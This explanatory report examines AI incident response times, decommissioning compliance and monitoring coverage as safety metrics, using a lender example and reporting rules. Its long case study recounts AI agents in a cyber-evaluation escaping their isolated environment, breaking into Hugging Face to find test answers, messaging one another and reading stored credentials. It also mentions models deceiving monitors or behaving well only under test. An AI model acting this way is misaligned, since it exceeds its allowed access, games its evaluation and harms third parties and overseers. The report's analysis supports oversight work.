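# Measuring AI incident response time and model decommissioning compliance as organisational safety metrics

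## What are these metrics, and why do organisations keep them?

AI incident response time, decommission compliance and third-party monitoring coverage measure an organisation's own conduct once an AI system is in use. AI incident response time is how long the organisation takes to notice that an AI system is doing harm, stop it and fix the cause. Decommission compliance is the share of AI systems due for retirement that the organisation fully retired on time. Third-party monitoring coverage is usually the share of AI from other companies that the organisation monitors, but it can also mean the share of a developer's systems that outsiders can check.

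For example, a consumer lender might rent a chatbot from a software company and build its own model for scoring loan applications. One Monday the supplier updates the chatbot, which starts quoting customers an interest rate that the lender does not offer. Staff notice on Tuesday afternoon and switch it off within the hour. The response time includes both the delay before they notice and the time they take to switch it off. In the same year the lender plans to retire four old models. It retires three on schedule, but a forgotten branch application keeps sending cases to the fourth, an earlier version of the scoring model, for months after the agreed date, so decommission compliance is 75%. The lender also buys a fraud detector and a tool for sorting job applications but does not check how either behaves, so its monitoring covers one of the three systems it gets from suppliers.

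### Why testing before release is not enough

Developers test AI systems before release with standard evaluations and with red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Both methods check for anticipated failures under controlled conditions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists three things they miss: behaviour that emerges only in use, deliberate attacks, and uses that nobody planned for.

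*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives a fuller account of why testing before release can miss risks from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Some risks arise only when a model interacts with other systems and determined attackers, and some harms build up slowly. A deceptive model might work out that it is being tested and behave well until the test ends. A model can also become more dangerous after release because users find new ways to build on it, such as by connecting it to tools or wrapping it in software that lets it act by itself.

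They illustrate the last point with an invented case. After a long period of safe use, a company raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour. The change makes home-built autonomous agents practical for the first time, and the company later learns from press reports that such agents are running a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. It restores a limit for everyone except safety-critical customers it had approved in advance. Testing the model before release would probably have missed the problem, because it arose from a later change to the prompt limit.

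So after release, the organisation still has to respond when a system fails, retire a system that should no longer run, and monitor what is running, including AI built by others. Automated monitoring covers only part of this work. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues, who found that people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. A single company also doesn't see all the warning signs. In the lender's case, the supplier holds the chatbot's technical records while the lender receives the complaints.

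### Metrics, targets and indicators

A metric is a quantity that somebody measures, and a target is the value that an organisation commits to reaching. For example, staff might have contained last year's chatbot failures in a median of five hours, where the median containment time is the metric, and the organisation might set a target of containing any serious failure within two hours. An organisation can keep a metric for years without setting a target, or set a very lax target for a good metric.

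A process measure records whether people carried out a step, such as disconnecting an old scoring model by the agreed date. An outcome measure records whether the step achieved its purpose, for instance by tracking how many customers received a wrong rate and how much money they lost. Decommissioning compliance and monitoring coverage are process measures. Response time is closer to an outcome measure because longer failures usually hurt more people, but it still describes the organisation's work, not the harm. For example, a chatbot that misquotes rates to forty thousand customers in an hour does more damage than one that misleads six people over a week.

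Organisations can also sort measures by timing. A leading indicator changes before harm occurs, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards. The number of customers who lost money is a lagging indicator. Overdue retirements are a leading indicator, and so is low monitoring coverage, since a tool that nobody watches is a danger even before it fails. Response time is a lagging indicator for the incident being timed, but it can also be a leading indicator, because a slow response to one incident suggests that the response to the next may be slow too.

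The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2011), which supervises national banks in the United States, recommended a similar pairing for models whose forecasts take years to check. Its guidance recommended using "early warning" metrics, which begin very shortly after a model goes into use, alongside back-testing, which compares forecasts with what later happened. The OCC said the early metrics should complement back-testing, not replace it. The same reasoning applies to AI. An early indicator is worth watching only if it is connected to harm, and establishing that connection requires outcome data.

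### Where the metrics come from

The vocabulary of response time comes from computer security. The 2012 edition of SP 800-61, the standard American guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divided incident response into four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. By recording timestamps at the boundaries between phases, an organisation can calculate how long it took to detect a problem and how long to contain it. In the current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) write that teams in 2012 usually finished within a day or two, but that recovery now often takes weeks or months. They have rearranged the phases under six continuous functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover.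 They also write that most incident response policies include performance measures.

How well this applies to AI is partly unsettled. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, Robert Saul, who runs incident response for Amazon Web Services customers, argued that the four phases still hold but that each needs rethinking. He writes in his abstract in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* that containment can mean choosing whether to kill an agent halfway through its task, return to an earlier version of a model, or cut off a store of documents that other systems depend on.

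The security definition of an incident is also a poor fit. It centres on events that jeopardise the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information "without lawful authority". The lender's chatbot gave wrong answers without anyone breaking into it. In *AI Incident Management*, a presentation at the same workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) therefore proposed separate guidance for two categories of incident, attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse or malfunction.

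The practice of keeping a model inventory comes from banking. The 2011 guidance advised banks to keep information on every model in use, under development "or recently retired", to put one party in charge of a firm-wide list, and to have internal auditors assess whether the list was accurate and complete. An organisation needs an AI inventory of this kind to measure decommission compliance and monitoring coverage, because it cannot calculate the share of systems retired or monitored without knowing how many there are. The OCC also expected banks to monitor models bought from vendors and to plan for a vendor withdrawing one.

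American regulators replaced that guidance in April 2026. The inventory passage in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) covers models under development or in use and no longer mentions retired ones. The new text still treats monitoring vendor models as sound practice but excludes generative and agentic AI. If the lender were a large American bank, the guidance would cover its scoring model but not its chatbot. The guidance is not enforceable, and according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it.

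All three duties come together in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST is now revising. The Core is a list of numbered outcomes, several of which bear directly on the metrics:

- Govern 1.6 calls for mechanisms to inventory AI systems.
- Govern 1.7 calls for processes and procedures for "decommissioning and phasing out AI systems safely", in a way that neither increases risks nor makes the organisation less trustworthy.
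- Measure 2.6 includes, among the things that safety metrics reflect, "response times for AI system failures".
- Manage 2.4 calls for mechanisms and clear responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate AI systems" whose performance or outcomes are "inconsistent with intended use".
- Manage 3.1 calls for regular monitoring of risks and benefits from third-party resources.
- Manage 4.1 calls for monitoring plans after deployment that cover, among other things, "decommissioning, incident response, recovery, and change management".
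- Manage 4.2 calls for measurable activities for continual improvement as an organisation updates its systems.
- Manage 4.3 calls for organisations to tell affected communities about incidents and errors, and to follow and document their processes for "tracking, responding to, and recovering from" them.

None of these items includes a number. An organisation could have the mechanisms of Manage 2.4 in place whether it takes four hours or four weeks to switch off a failing system, and a metric shows a manager or auditor the difference. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, covers much of the same material. NIST has matched its items to clauses of the standard's final draft. For example, it pairs the inventory item with the clauses on documenting data, tools, computing and staff.

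In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues drew on cybersecurity to make an early proposal for frontier models. They described five kinds of "deployment correction" for a model already in use. A developer can block particular users, limit how often people may use the model, remove or filter capabilities, forbid certain applications, or shut the model down, which may go as far as destroying it. The process for using these tools has four parts, which are preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. They wanted developers to set the triggers for action in advance and to write the right to make corrections into customers' contracts, because a developer that withdraws a model risks its reputation and may lose ground to less careful competitors. The proposal works only where the developer controls access. Once other people hold copies of a model, its developer can no longer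 switch it off, so a response time for doing so means little.

### Which events count as incidents

An organisation must decide what counts as an incident before it can time its responses. Broadly, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm. The main definitions differ on whether to include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, includes near misses. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or "near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. For an event to count as near harm, something outside the system must have prevented the harm, such as a worker cutting the power to a robot that is moving dangerously. A robot that detects its own abnormal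 movement and shuts down usually does not qualify. Anyone who uses this rule to measure response time will therefore miss most responses by built-in safeguards, which are the quickest.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, distinguishes incidents from hazards, while the database uses one word for both. Its *Name it to tame it* defines an incident as an event that leads to actual harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal protections, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

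Legal definitions are narrower still, since they decide who must report and by when. Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" must involve death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses do not qualify. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, covers "critical safety incidents" at frontier developers. Three of its four categories require actual harm: death or injury after someone tampers with or steals a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth requires no actual harm and covers a model that deceives its own developer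 to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Sidhu and colleagues note that New York has since adopted California's definition, replacing a draft threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

On a plain reading, the four definitions sort some sample events as follows.

| Event | AI Incident Database | OECD | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
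|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scoring model unlawfully rejects loan applicants because of their ethnicity | Incident | Incident | Serious incident | Not covered |
| A chatbot misquotes a rate and one customer loses €200 | Incident | Arguable | Not covered | Not covered |
| A fraudster with a cloned voice almost obtains a transfer, but a bank clerk stops it | Incident (near harm) | Hazard | Not covered | Not covered |
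| A frontier model deceives its developer's monitors and raises catastrophic risk, but nobody is hurt | Only if harm nearly followed | Hazard | Not covered | Critical safety incident |

A lender that counted only serious incidents as the EU defines them might truthfully report none in a year when it would report a dozen under the database's definition. Even under a single definition, the count may be uncertain because the facts are unclear. In an early sample of 100 cases, coders for the AI Incident Database found that 41 involved actual harm and 15 were near misses, but they could not tell whether harm had occurred in the other 44. If only actual harm counted, the total could therefore be anywhere from 41 to 85.

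Repeated incidents are also hard to count, which Sidhu and colleagues list among the field's open problems. If the lender's chatbot gives the same wrong rate to 400 customers, the lender can record one incident or 400. If the fault returns a month after the repair, the lender can open a new case or reopen the old one. Reopening the old case changes its repair time from one day to more than a month.

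## When does the clock start and stop in an AI incident?

Every response time is the difference between two timestamps, so an organisation has to decide which two to use. Eight moments in an incident are worth recording, and they usually occur in the order below. The hours are invented for the example of the lender whose rented chatbot misquotes an interest rate.

| Timestamp | What happens | The lender's chatbot |
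|---|---|---|
| Onset | The harmful or unintended behaviour begins, whether or not anyone knows | Monday 09:00: the supplier's update goes live |
| First signal | Evidence of the problem reaches the organisation | Monday 15:00: a customer emails about the rate |
| Recognition | Somebody there realises that something is wrong | Tuesday 14:00: a clerk checks the email against the price list |
| Escalation | The news reaches a person with authority to act | Tuesday 14:20: the clerk phones the head of operations |
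| Containment | The behaviour can do no further harm | Tuesday 14:50: the lender switches the chatbot off |
| Remediation | The organisation has fixed the cause and checked the fix | Thursday 14:00: the corrected chatbot passes its tests |
| Notification | The organisation tells an authority or the people affected | Friday 10:00: the lender writes to its customers |
| Public disclosure | The organisation tells everyone | The next Monday, 10:00: the lender posts a statement |

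The order can change. A company may learn of its own incident from the press, in which case disclosure comes before recognition, and it may have to notify an authority before it has found the cause.

Subtracting one timestamp from another gives the response-time metrics.

| Metric | Formula | The lender's result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | recognition − onset | 29 hours |
| Time to contain | containment − recognition | 50 minutes |
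| Time to remediate | remediation − recognition | 48 hours |
| Time to notify | notification − recognition | 68 hours |
| Time to disclose | public disclosure − recognition | 140 hours |
| Exposure time | containment − onset | 29 hours 50 minutes |

If the lender published only its time to contain, it would report 50 minutes for an incident in which customers saw the wrong rate for almost 30 hours. Exposure time, the time to detect plus the time to contain, is closer to how long customers were affected.

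The other two timestamps help show where the time went. The lender waited six hours for the first evidence and then left it unread for 23. Better monitoring might shorten the six hours, but shortening the 23 would require somebody to read customers' emails on the day they arrive. Likewise, it took 20 of the 50 minutes to reach a person who could switch off the chatbot and the other 30 for that person to do it.

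### Four meanings of MTTR

The average of these intervals is often called MTTR, or "mean time to R", where R can stand for respond, repair, resolve or recover. The interval ends at a different point depending on which word is used.

Suppose the lender puts the corrected chatbot back into service at 17:00 on Thursday and closes the case 14 days after the clerk's discovery, once it has compensated the last customer. Measured from recognition, the lender took 50 minutes to respond, 48 hours to repair the fault, 51 hours to recover service and 14 days to resolve the incident. Any of these could appear in a report as MTTR, although the largest is about 400 times the smallest.

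Teams also start the clock at different points, some at recognition and others at the first alert or at onset. Counting from onset would add 29 hours to each of the lender's figures.

Recovery can also come before repair. If the supplier had restored the previous version on Tuesday evening, the lender would have had a working chatbot about two days before anyone corrected the faulty update. Anyone comparing two suppliers by MTTR should therefore ask each which two timestamps it uses. A name such as "mean hours from recognition to containment" is clumsy but identifies both.

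### Why AI incidents are hard to time

Many AI failures, unlike a server crash, don't begin at a particular moment. The lender's scoring model, for instance, may slowly get worse at judging applicants as their circumstances drift away from those of the people whose records it learned from. By spring it is turning down many people who would have repaid, but nobody can say which day this began. The lender could date the onset from the first applicant the model wrongly refused, or from the day the error rate crossed a limit the lender had set in advance. The second date is later, so it gives a shorter time to detect. When the onset is uncertain, reporting an earliest and a latest date is more honest than reporting a single one.

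The first signal is hard to date when an incident does a small amount of harm to many people. One customer who emails about an odd interest rate may have misread it. After forty such emails the pattern is clear, and the first email turns out to have been a signal, though staff had much less reason to think so when they read it.

Because the lender and its supplier each see only part of the evidence, their clocks start at different moments. If the lender phones the supplier on Tuesday at 15:00 and the supplier withdraws its update by 16:00, the supplier can record a response of one hour. That figure is correct as a time to contain, but it omits the 30 hours the update had been live before the lender phoned.

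Fixes are often partial. The supplier might correct the rate in English while the chatbot still misquotes it in Spanish. Even thorough testing leaves some doubt, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If 2,000 independent test conversations contain no misquotes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, at 95% confidence. For a chatbot that holds 40,000 conversations a month, that would be up to about 60 misquotes a month. Because testing can't provide certainty, an organisation has to decide beforehand how much is enough to record the incident as contained.

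Automatic safeguards cause the opposite problem. If a cut-off stops the chatbot before anyone has recognised the fault, the time to contain is negative. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends such cut-offs for accidental losses of control, modelled on trading halts in financial markets and emergency shutdowns in nuclear plants. Some failures may happen faster than people can make decisions. In these cases, an organisation can record the time to contain as zero and note that a safeguard acted. Exposure time needs no adjustment, since it doesn't depend on when anyone noticed the fault.

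### What counts as containment

Stopping harm is a separate step from removing its cause. Gruetzemacher's framework for catastrophes in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control divides the response into containment and "threat neutralization". A contained system can no longer operate freely, but it may still exist. If people lift the containment before neutralizing the threat, the danger returns. In an accident, neutralizing the threat may only require disabling the mechanism through which several systems were interacting. It may be harder with a hostile system, which might have left dormant copies elsewhere.

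The same distinction applies to the lender's chatbot. Switching it off contains the fault, but switching it on again without a correction brings the fault back. A lender that measured only time to contain could record an excellent result for each shutdown without ever correcting the fault.

Containment also varies in extent. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes restrictions on what a system can do from restrictions on where or how people may use it. Restrictions on what it can do range from disabling one feature of a chatbot to taking a whole model out of service. Restrictions on use include halting a system in one country, pausing its rollout or confining it to lower-risk work.

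One of their cases shows how far apart the different end points can be. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data after a breach exposed conversations and payment information. It gave the company 20 days to report the steps it had taken. OpenAI blocked access in Italy, fixed several of the violations and resumed the service that spring, while the authority kept investigating. The service therefore recovered before the case was resolved, and the block never affected users in other countries.

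Popchanovska and colleagues studied what organisations and others do after AI incidents, using 9,705 entries from three public collections: 7,027 from the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, 1,478 from the AIAAIC Repository and 1,200 from the AI Incident Database. They used one news article for each entry. The language model GPT-5-mini listed the actions that each article reported after the incident, and found none in 2,803 articles. It then classified 6,893 of the rest (a formatting fault lost nine), giving each entry up to five labels from a list of 32. Twenty-three labels came from an earlier taxonomy that MIT researchers had built from published frameworks. Popchanovska and colleagues added the other nine to cover responses that the earlier taxonomy lacked or had merged with others.

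Restrictions on a system or its use appeared in 19.5% to 25.2% of the classified entries, depending on the collection. Investigations were more common (30.1% to 42.8%), as was action by courts, police or regulators (33.5% to 44.6%). Public denial or avoidance appeared in 3.3% to 4.4%.

The share of AI failures that organisations contain may differ from the quarter or so in these figures. Some containment is counted under another label, which covers the wider work of containing harm and restoring service and appeared in 347 of the 1,127 classified entries from the AI Incident Database. Journalists also hear about lawsuits more readily than about changes that engineers make. Because each entry draws on one article, the count misses shutdowns mentioned only in later articles. It can also include containment that never happened, because some articles report promises that the company may not have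 kept.

The classification seems reasonably reliable, though it involves a lot of judgement. Two people independently labelled the same 300 entries and chose identical sets of labels for only 81. The model's labels matched each person's more closely than the two people's labels matched each other. In a separate check on 100 articles, a second language model rated 86.7% of the extracted statements as faithful to the source. The study gives a useful list of things that can count as containment, but it does not measure how long any of them took.

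### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

Few companies publish enough timestamps for outsiders to calculate a response time. OpenAI did after an incident in July 2026, when it was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the test, ExploitGym, in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet, with some safeguards disabled to measure the models' full ability. AI agents taking the test escaped this environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to find the test's answers.

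The technical report from OpenAI supports the following timeline, with hours in UTC.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advise that nobody needs to stop it |
| 5 July | A second alert follows the failure of an internal server. Responders find that agents had taken control of it, take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
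| 7 July | Cybersecurity testing resumes |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | Another alert comes at 12:03. Responders begin stopping the test runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the activity to the intrusion, informs Hugging Face and blocks any new runs of the test |
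| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its models' part in the incident |

OpenAI dates its initial containment to 20 July. How long the response took depends on where the count begins.

| Start of the count | Days to 20 July |
|---|---|
| 19 July, the last alert | 1 |
| 8 July, outside access | 12 |
| 5 July, the second alert | 15 |
| 27 June, the first alert | 23 |
| About 26 May, the first sighting by staff | 55 |

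It is also debatable when the clock should stop. Responders began stopping runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the 19 July alert, but OpenAI did not finish shutting down the models concerned until 29 July.

If the incident began on 8 July and was recognised on 19 July, the time to detect was about eleven and a half days and the time to contain was about one day, which together make up the 12 days of exposure. The one-day figure is accurate, but it covers only the part of the incident that OpenAI handled quickly. It also has little to do with the harm to Hugging Face, because the intrusion there had ended six days before the alert. OpenAI's response did limit damage to its own systems, where hours mattered. At 14:43 on 19 July, after the alert but almost three hours before anyone began stopping the runs, agents were reading 956 secrets from OpenAI's credential store.

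The 23-day figure arguably combines two incidents. The alert of 27 June concerned activity inside OpenAI's own environment, and on 5 and 6 July staff closed the weakness that the agents had used. The agents that reached Hugging Face used a different weakness, which nobody had known about. If they are counted separately, the first incident took eight days to contain, from the alert to the removal of the server on 5 July, and the second took one day.

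But the case for a single incident seems stronger. The same kind of test was running both times, and agents were outside again within a day or so of its resumption. The repairs had closed one route but had not changed the agents' tendency to look for others. On 27 June, OpenAI already had an alert, and the people who had traced it to the test decided to let the run continue. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. The 23 days therefore measure how long the company continued after its first good opportunity to stop, which the one-day figure leaves out.

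This was more a failure of escalation than of detection. Responders had known since 27 June that the agents were leaving messages for one another, but in early July the leaders in charge of incident response still did not understand that this was happening or why it mattered. OpenAI has since adopted 30-minute goals for alerting staff and for pausing activity that they can't show to be harmless. It also estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the intrusion at Hugging Face. That estimate may well be right, but an earlier page would have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the test.

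The evidence was also divided between two companies. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI asked, as a worried customer, whether it had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again because its investigators had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Drawing on a talk by OpenAI, Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it already had, because the intruder had used them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. It took the companies four days from the first disclosure to combine their evidence.

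Outsiders could not have worked out most of this until OpenAI published its report. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, set out the dates that were public on 29 July. They included the start and end of the attack and both companies' disclosures, but not the day OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. Readers could calculate the 12 days between the start of the attack on 9 July and OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, but not the time to detect or the time to contain.

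### Hugging Face's own response

Hugging Face's times are shorter and less exact. By OpenAI's account, the agents first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face production machine at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. The last action that Hugging Face could recover was at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, according to the company's summary, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The interval is 57 hours and 36 minutes, which fits the "roughly two and a half days" that *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes from Hugging Face. The summary's record begins at 02:28 on 9 July, when the agents were still preparing the attack from other companies' systems. Counting from then would give almost four and a half days.

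It is unclear how the two and a half days divide between detection and containment. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, places the detection "earlier this week" and the spread of the intrusion over a weekend, but gives no hour for detection or containment. Tom's Hardware, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. This is hard to reconcile with the disclosure. If the attack ended on the Monday, the company would have detected it on the Saturday, in the previous week. If the company detected it on the Monday, the attack would have ended on Wednesday 15 July, two days after the last recovered action. Staff may have finished removing the intruder's access on that Wednesday, but that is a guess. Hugging Face could have taken anything from a few hours to more than two days to notice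 the intrusion.

Even so, Hugging Face noticed and disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI knew its own models were involved. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because a company whose production systems are under attack is likely to see more obvious signs than one whose test is going wrong. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July make it less unfair.

Preparation affected the speed of Hugging Face's investigation. The company wanted AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions, but the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack commands because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to an open-weight model, which anybody can download, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis then took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face now advises other companies to choose and check such a model before they need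 it.

The company also said it had improved its detection and alerting so that a high-severity signal now "pages a responder in minutes, any day of the week". This shortens the time a signal takes to reach someone who can act on it, which accounted for most of the delay with the lender's chatbot. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on a weekend too, and the last arrived at about five in the morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

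## What deadlines do laws and companies set?

Most legal deadlines for AI incidents limit how long a company may wait before telling an authority, but very few limit how long it may take to stop the harm. A developer could therefore meet its reporting deadline while its system is still causing harm.

The table lists the main reporting deadlines for AI developers in the European Union and the United States.

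| Rule | Who must report | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Awareness of a serious incident | 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other cases | The national market surveillance authority |
| EU general-purpose AI code of practice, Commitment 9 | Developers of the most capable models that signed the code | Awareness that their model was involved | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm | The European Commission's AI Office |
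| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| California's SB 53, imminent danger | Frontier developers | Discovery that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | The police or another suitable authority |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Determining that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | The state of New York |
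| US securities rules | Public companies | Determining that a cybersecurity incident is material to investors | 4 business days | Investors |

The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting limit, which is short by the standards of the field. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington research institute, contrasts this limit with the tiered schemes found elsewhere. The tiers depend on more than the severity of the harm. A company has ten days to report a death but two to report a crippled power grid, probably because a disruption may still be spreading and an authority can help to limit it.

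Each of these deadlines runs from when the company learns or decides something, so slow detection doesn't make the company miss it. If a fault began in January and the company noticed it on 1 June, a 15-day limit would expire on 16 June. The four-day limit in the securities rule can start even later. Merken and Scarcella explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026) that this limit applies only if the company determines that the incident is material, which may take a while.

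OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July 2026. If all the limits had applied from that day, the 72-hour limit would have ended on 23 July, the EU code's five-day limit on 25 July and California's 15-day limit on 4 August. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, before all three deadlines, although staff had first seen an agent online without permission in May. A company can therefore meet every deadline even if the incident itself lasts a long time.

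### The European deadlines

Article 73 binds the provider, which is the company that puts a system on the market, or into use, under its own name. It covers only "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI for hiring, education and credit scoring. The lender from the earlier examples built its own scoring model, so it is that model's provider. If its staff discover in March 2028 that the model has been unlawfully rejecting applicants because of their ethnicity, the lender has at most 15 days from that discovery to report it, however long the model had been doing this.

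The 15 days are a maximum. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and it may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. During its investigation, it must also tell the authority before changing the system in a way that could affect later work on the causes. If the lender wanted to retrain the faulty model the same afternoon, it might therefore have to report that afternoon.

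The authority then has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures. This is the closest Article 73 comes to a numerical deadline for stopping harm, and it binds the authority, not the company. If a provider used its full 15 days to report, the authority could have until day 22 to act. The Act requires providers to correct, disable or withdraw a system that breaks its rules "immediately", but sets no specific number of days.

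The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the Act's general application date remained 2 August 2026, except for provisions with their own dates. The rules for high-risk systems are among these exceptions. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment or access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

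Article 73 is outside the chapter that contains the high-risk requirements, so on its face it has applied since August 2026. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the postponement as covering the provisions that define the legal framework for those systems. The duty therefore probably exists but applies to almost no systems until December 2027. Even then, older systems may be exempt, because the Act gives high-risk systems already on the market a grace period that lasts until their design changes significantly. A lender that keeps its old scoring model unchanged could stay outside the duty for years.

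To help companies prepare, the Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 on 26 September 2025. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* describes it as help for both providers and deployers, the organisations that use a system somebody else supplied. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider. The amendments also gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists among the changes companies should prepare for. Some reports will go to the Office instead of a national authority.

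The AI Act already places a separate duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice turns this into specific deadlines for the companies that sign it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it must still report serious incidents but is not bound by the code's deadlines.

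Commitment 9 of the code also requires the developer to update its report at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and to submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. If the Hugging Face incident counted as resolved on 29 July, when OpenAI finished shutting down the models concerned, the final report would have been due by 27 September. These deadlines don't limit how long the repair takes. A developer could take a year to fix a fault and still meet every deadline if it submitted about a dozen updates and the final report on time.

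### American rules

The United States has no equivalent at federal level. Merken and Scarcella found no broad legal requirement for AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. The rules that do exist were written for other purposes. Besides the securities rule, all 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal data, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that conceals known weaknesses or makes false claims about its safeguards. None of these rules may apply when a company finds alarming behaviour in testing.

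In October 2026 the White House demanded immediate disclosure of AI incidents. The same month NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary incident practices for companies. Compliance with an "immediate" deadline is harder to measure than compliance with a 72-hour one, because someone still has to decide which event starts the clock and how many hours later a disclosure stops being immediate.

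The states have gone further. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Under this approach, they write, companies design their own risk management and must disclose it, and government has the power to check. That design explains why California has a deadline for reporting but none for containment, where the developer decides how fast its incident response system should work. The developer's published framework must describe that system, and the developer must review the framework every year, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*

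OpenAI addresses this requirement in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as its public summary for the EU code. The framework refers to an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan and outlines the steps. Staff may learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. They judge whether it qualifies and how severe it is, response teams investigate and contain it, and the company determines whether it must report it. If so, it will report "within the required deadlines". The framework sets no deadlines for the earlier steps.

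The law may encourage companies not to publish containment deadlines. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, including violations of the developer's own framework. If a company wrote "we will contain severe incidents within one hour" into that framework, the state could enforce what had been an internal goal. Describing only its procedures would carry much less risk. That companies omit deadlines for this reason is a guess, but the incentive is real, and it discourages them from publishing the figure that would best indicate how long people are exposed to harm.

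### OpenAI's 30-minute goals

OpenAI published response deadlines in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident. Its monitors read models' chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts) and actions, looking for behaviour such as deception, sabotage or attempts to get round safeguards. When they flag something, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

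Suppose a monitor flags an agent at noon and the system takes the full time allowed to alert staff, who hear of it at 12:30 and must decide by 13:00. Containment would begin about an hour after the flag and be complete once the pause takes effect.

On 19 July, responders took more than five hours to begin stopping the test runs. A pause within half an hour of the alert would probably have come before the agents read OpenAI's stored secrets.

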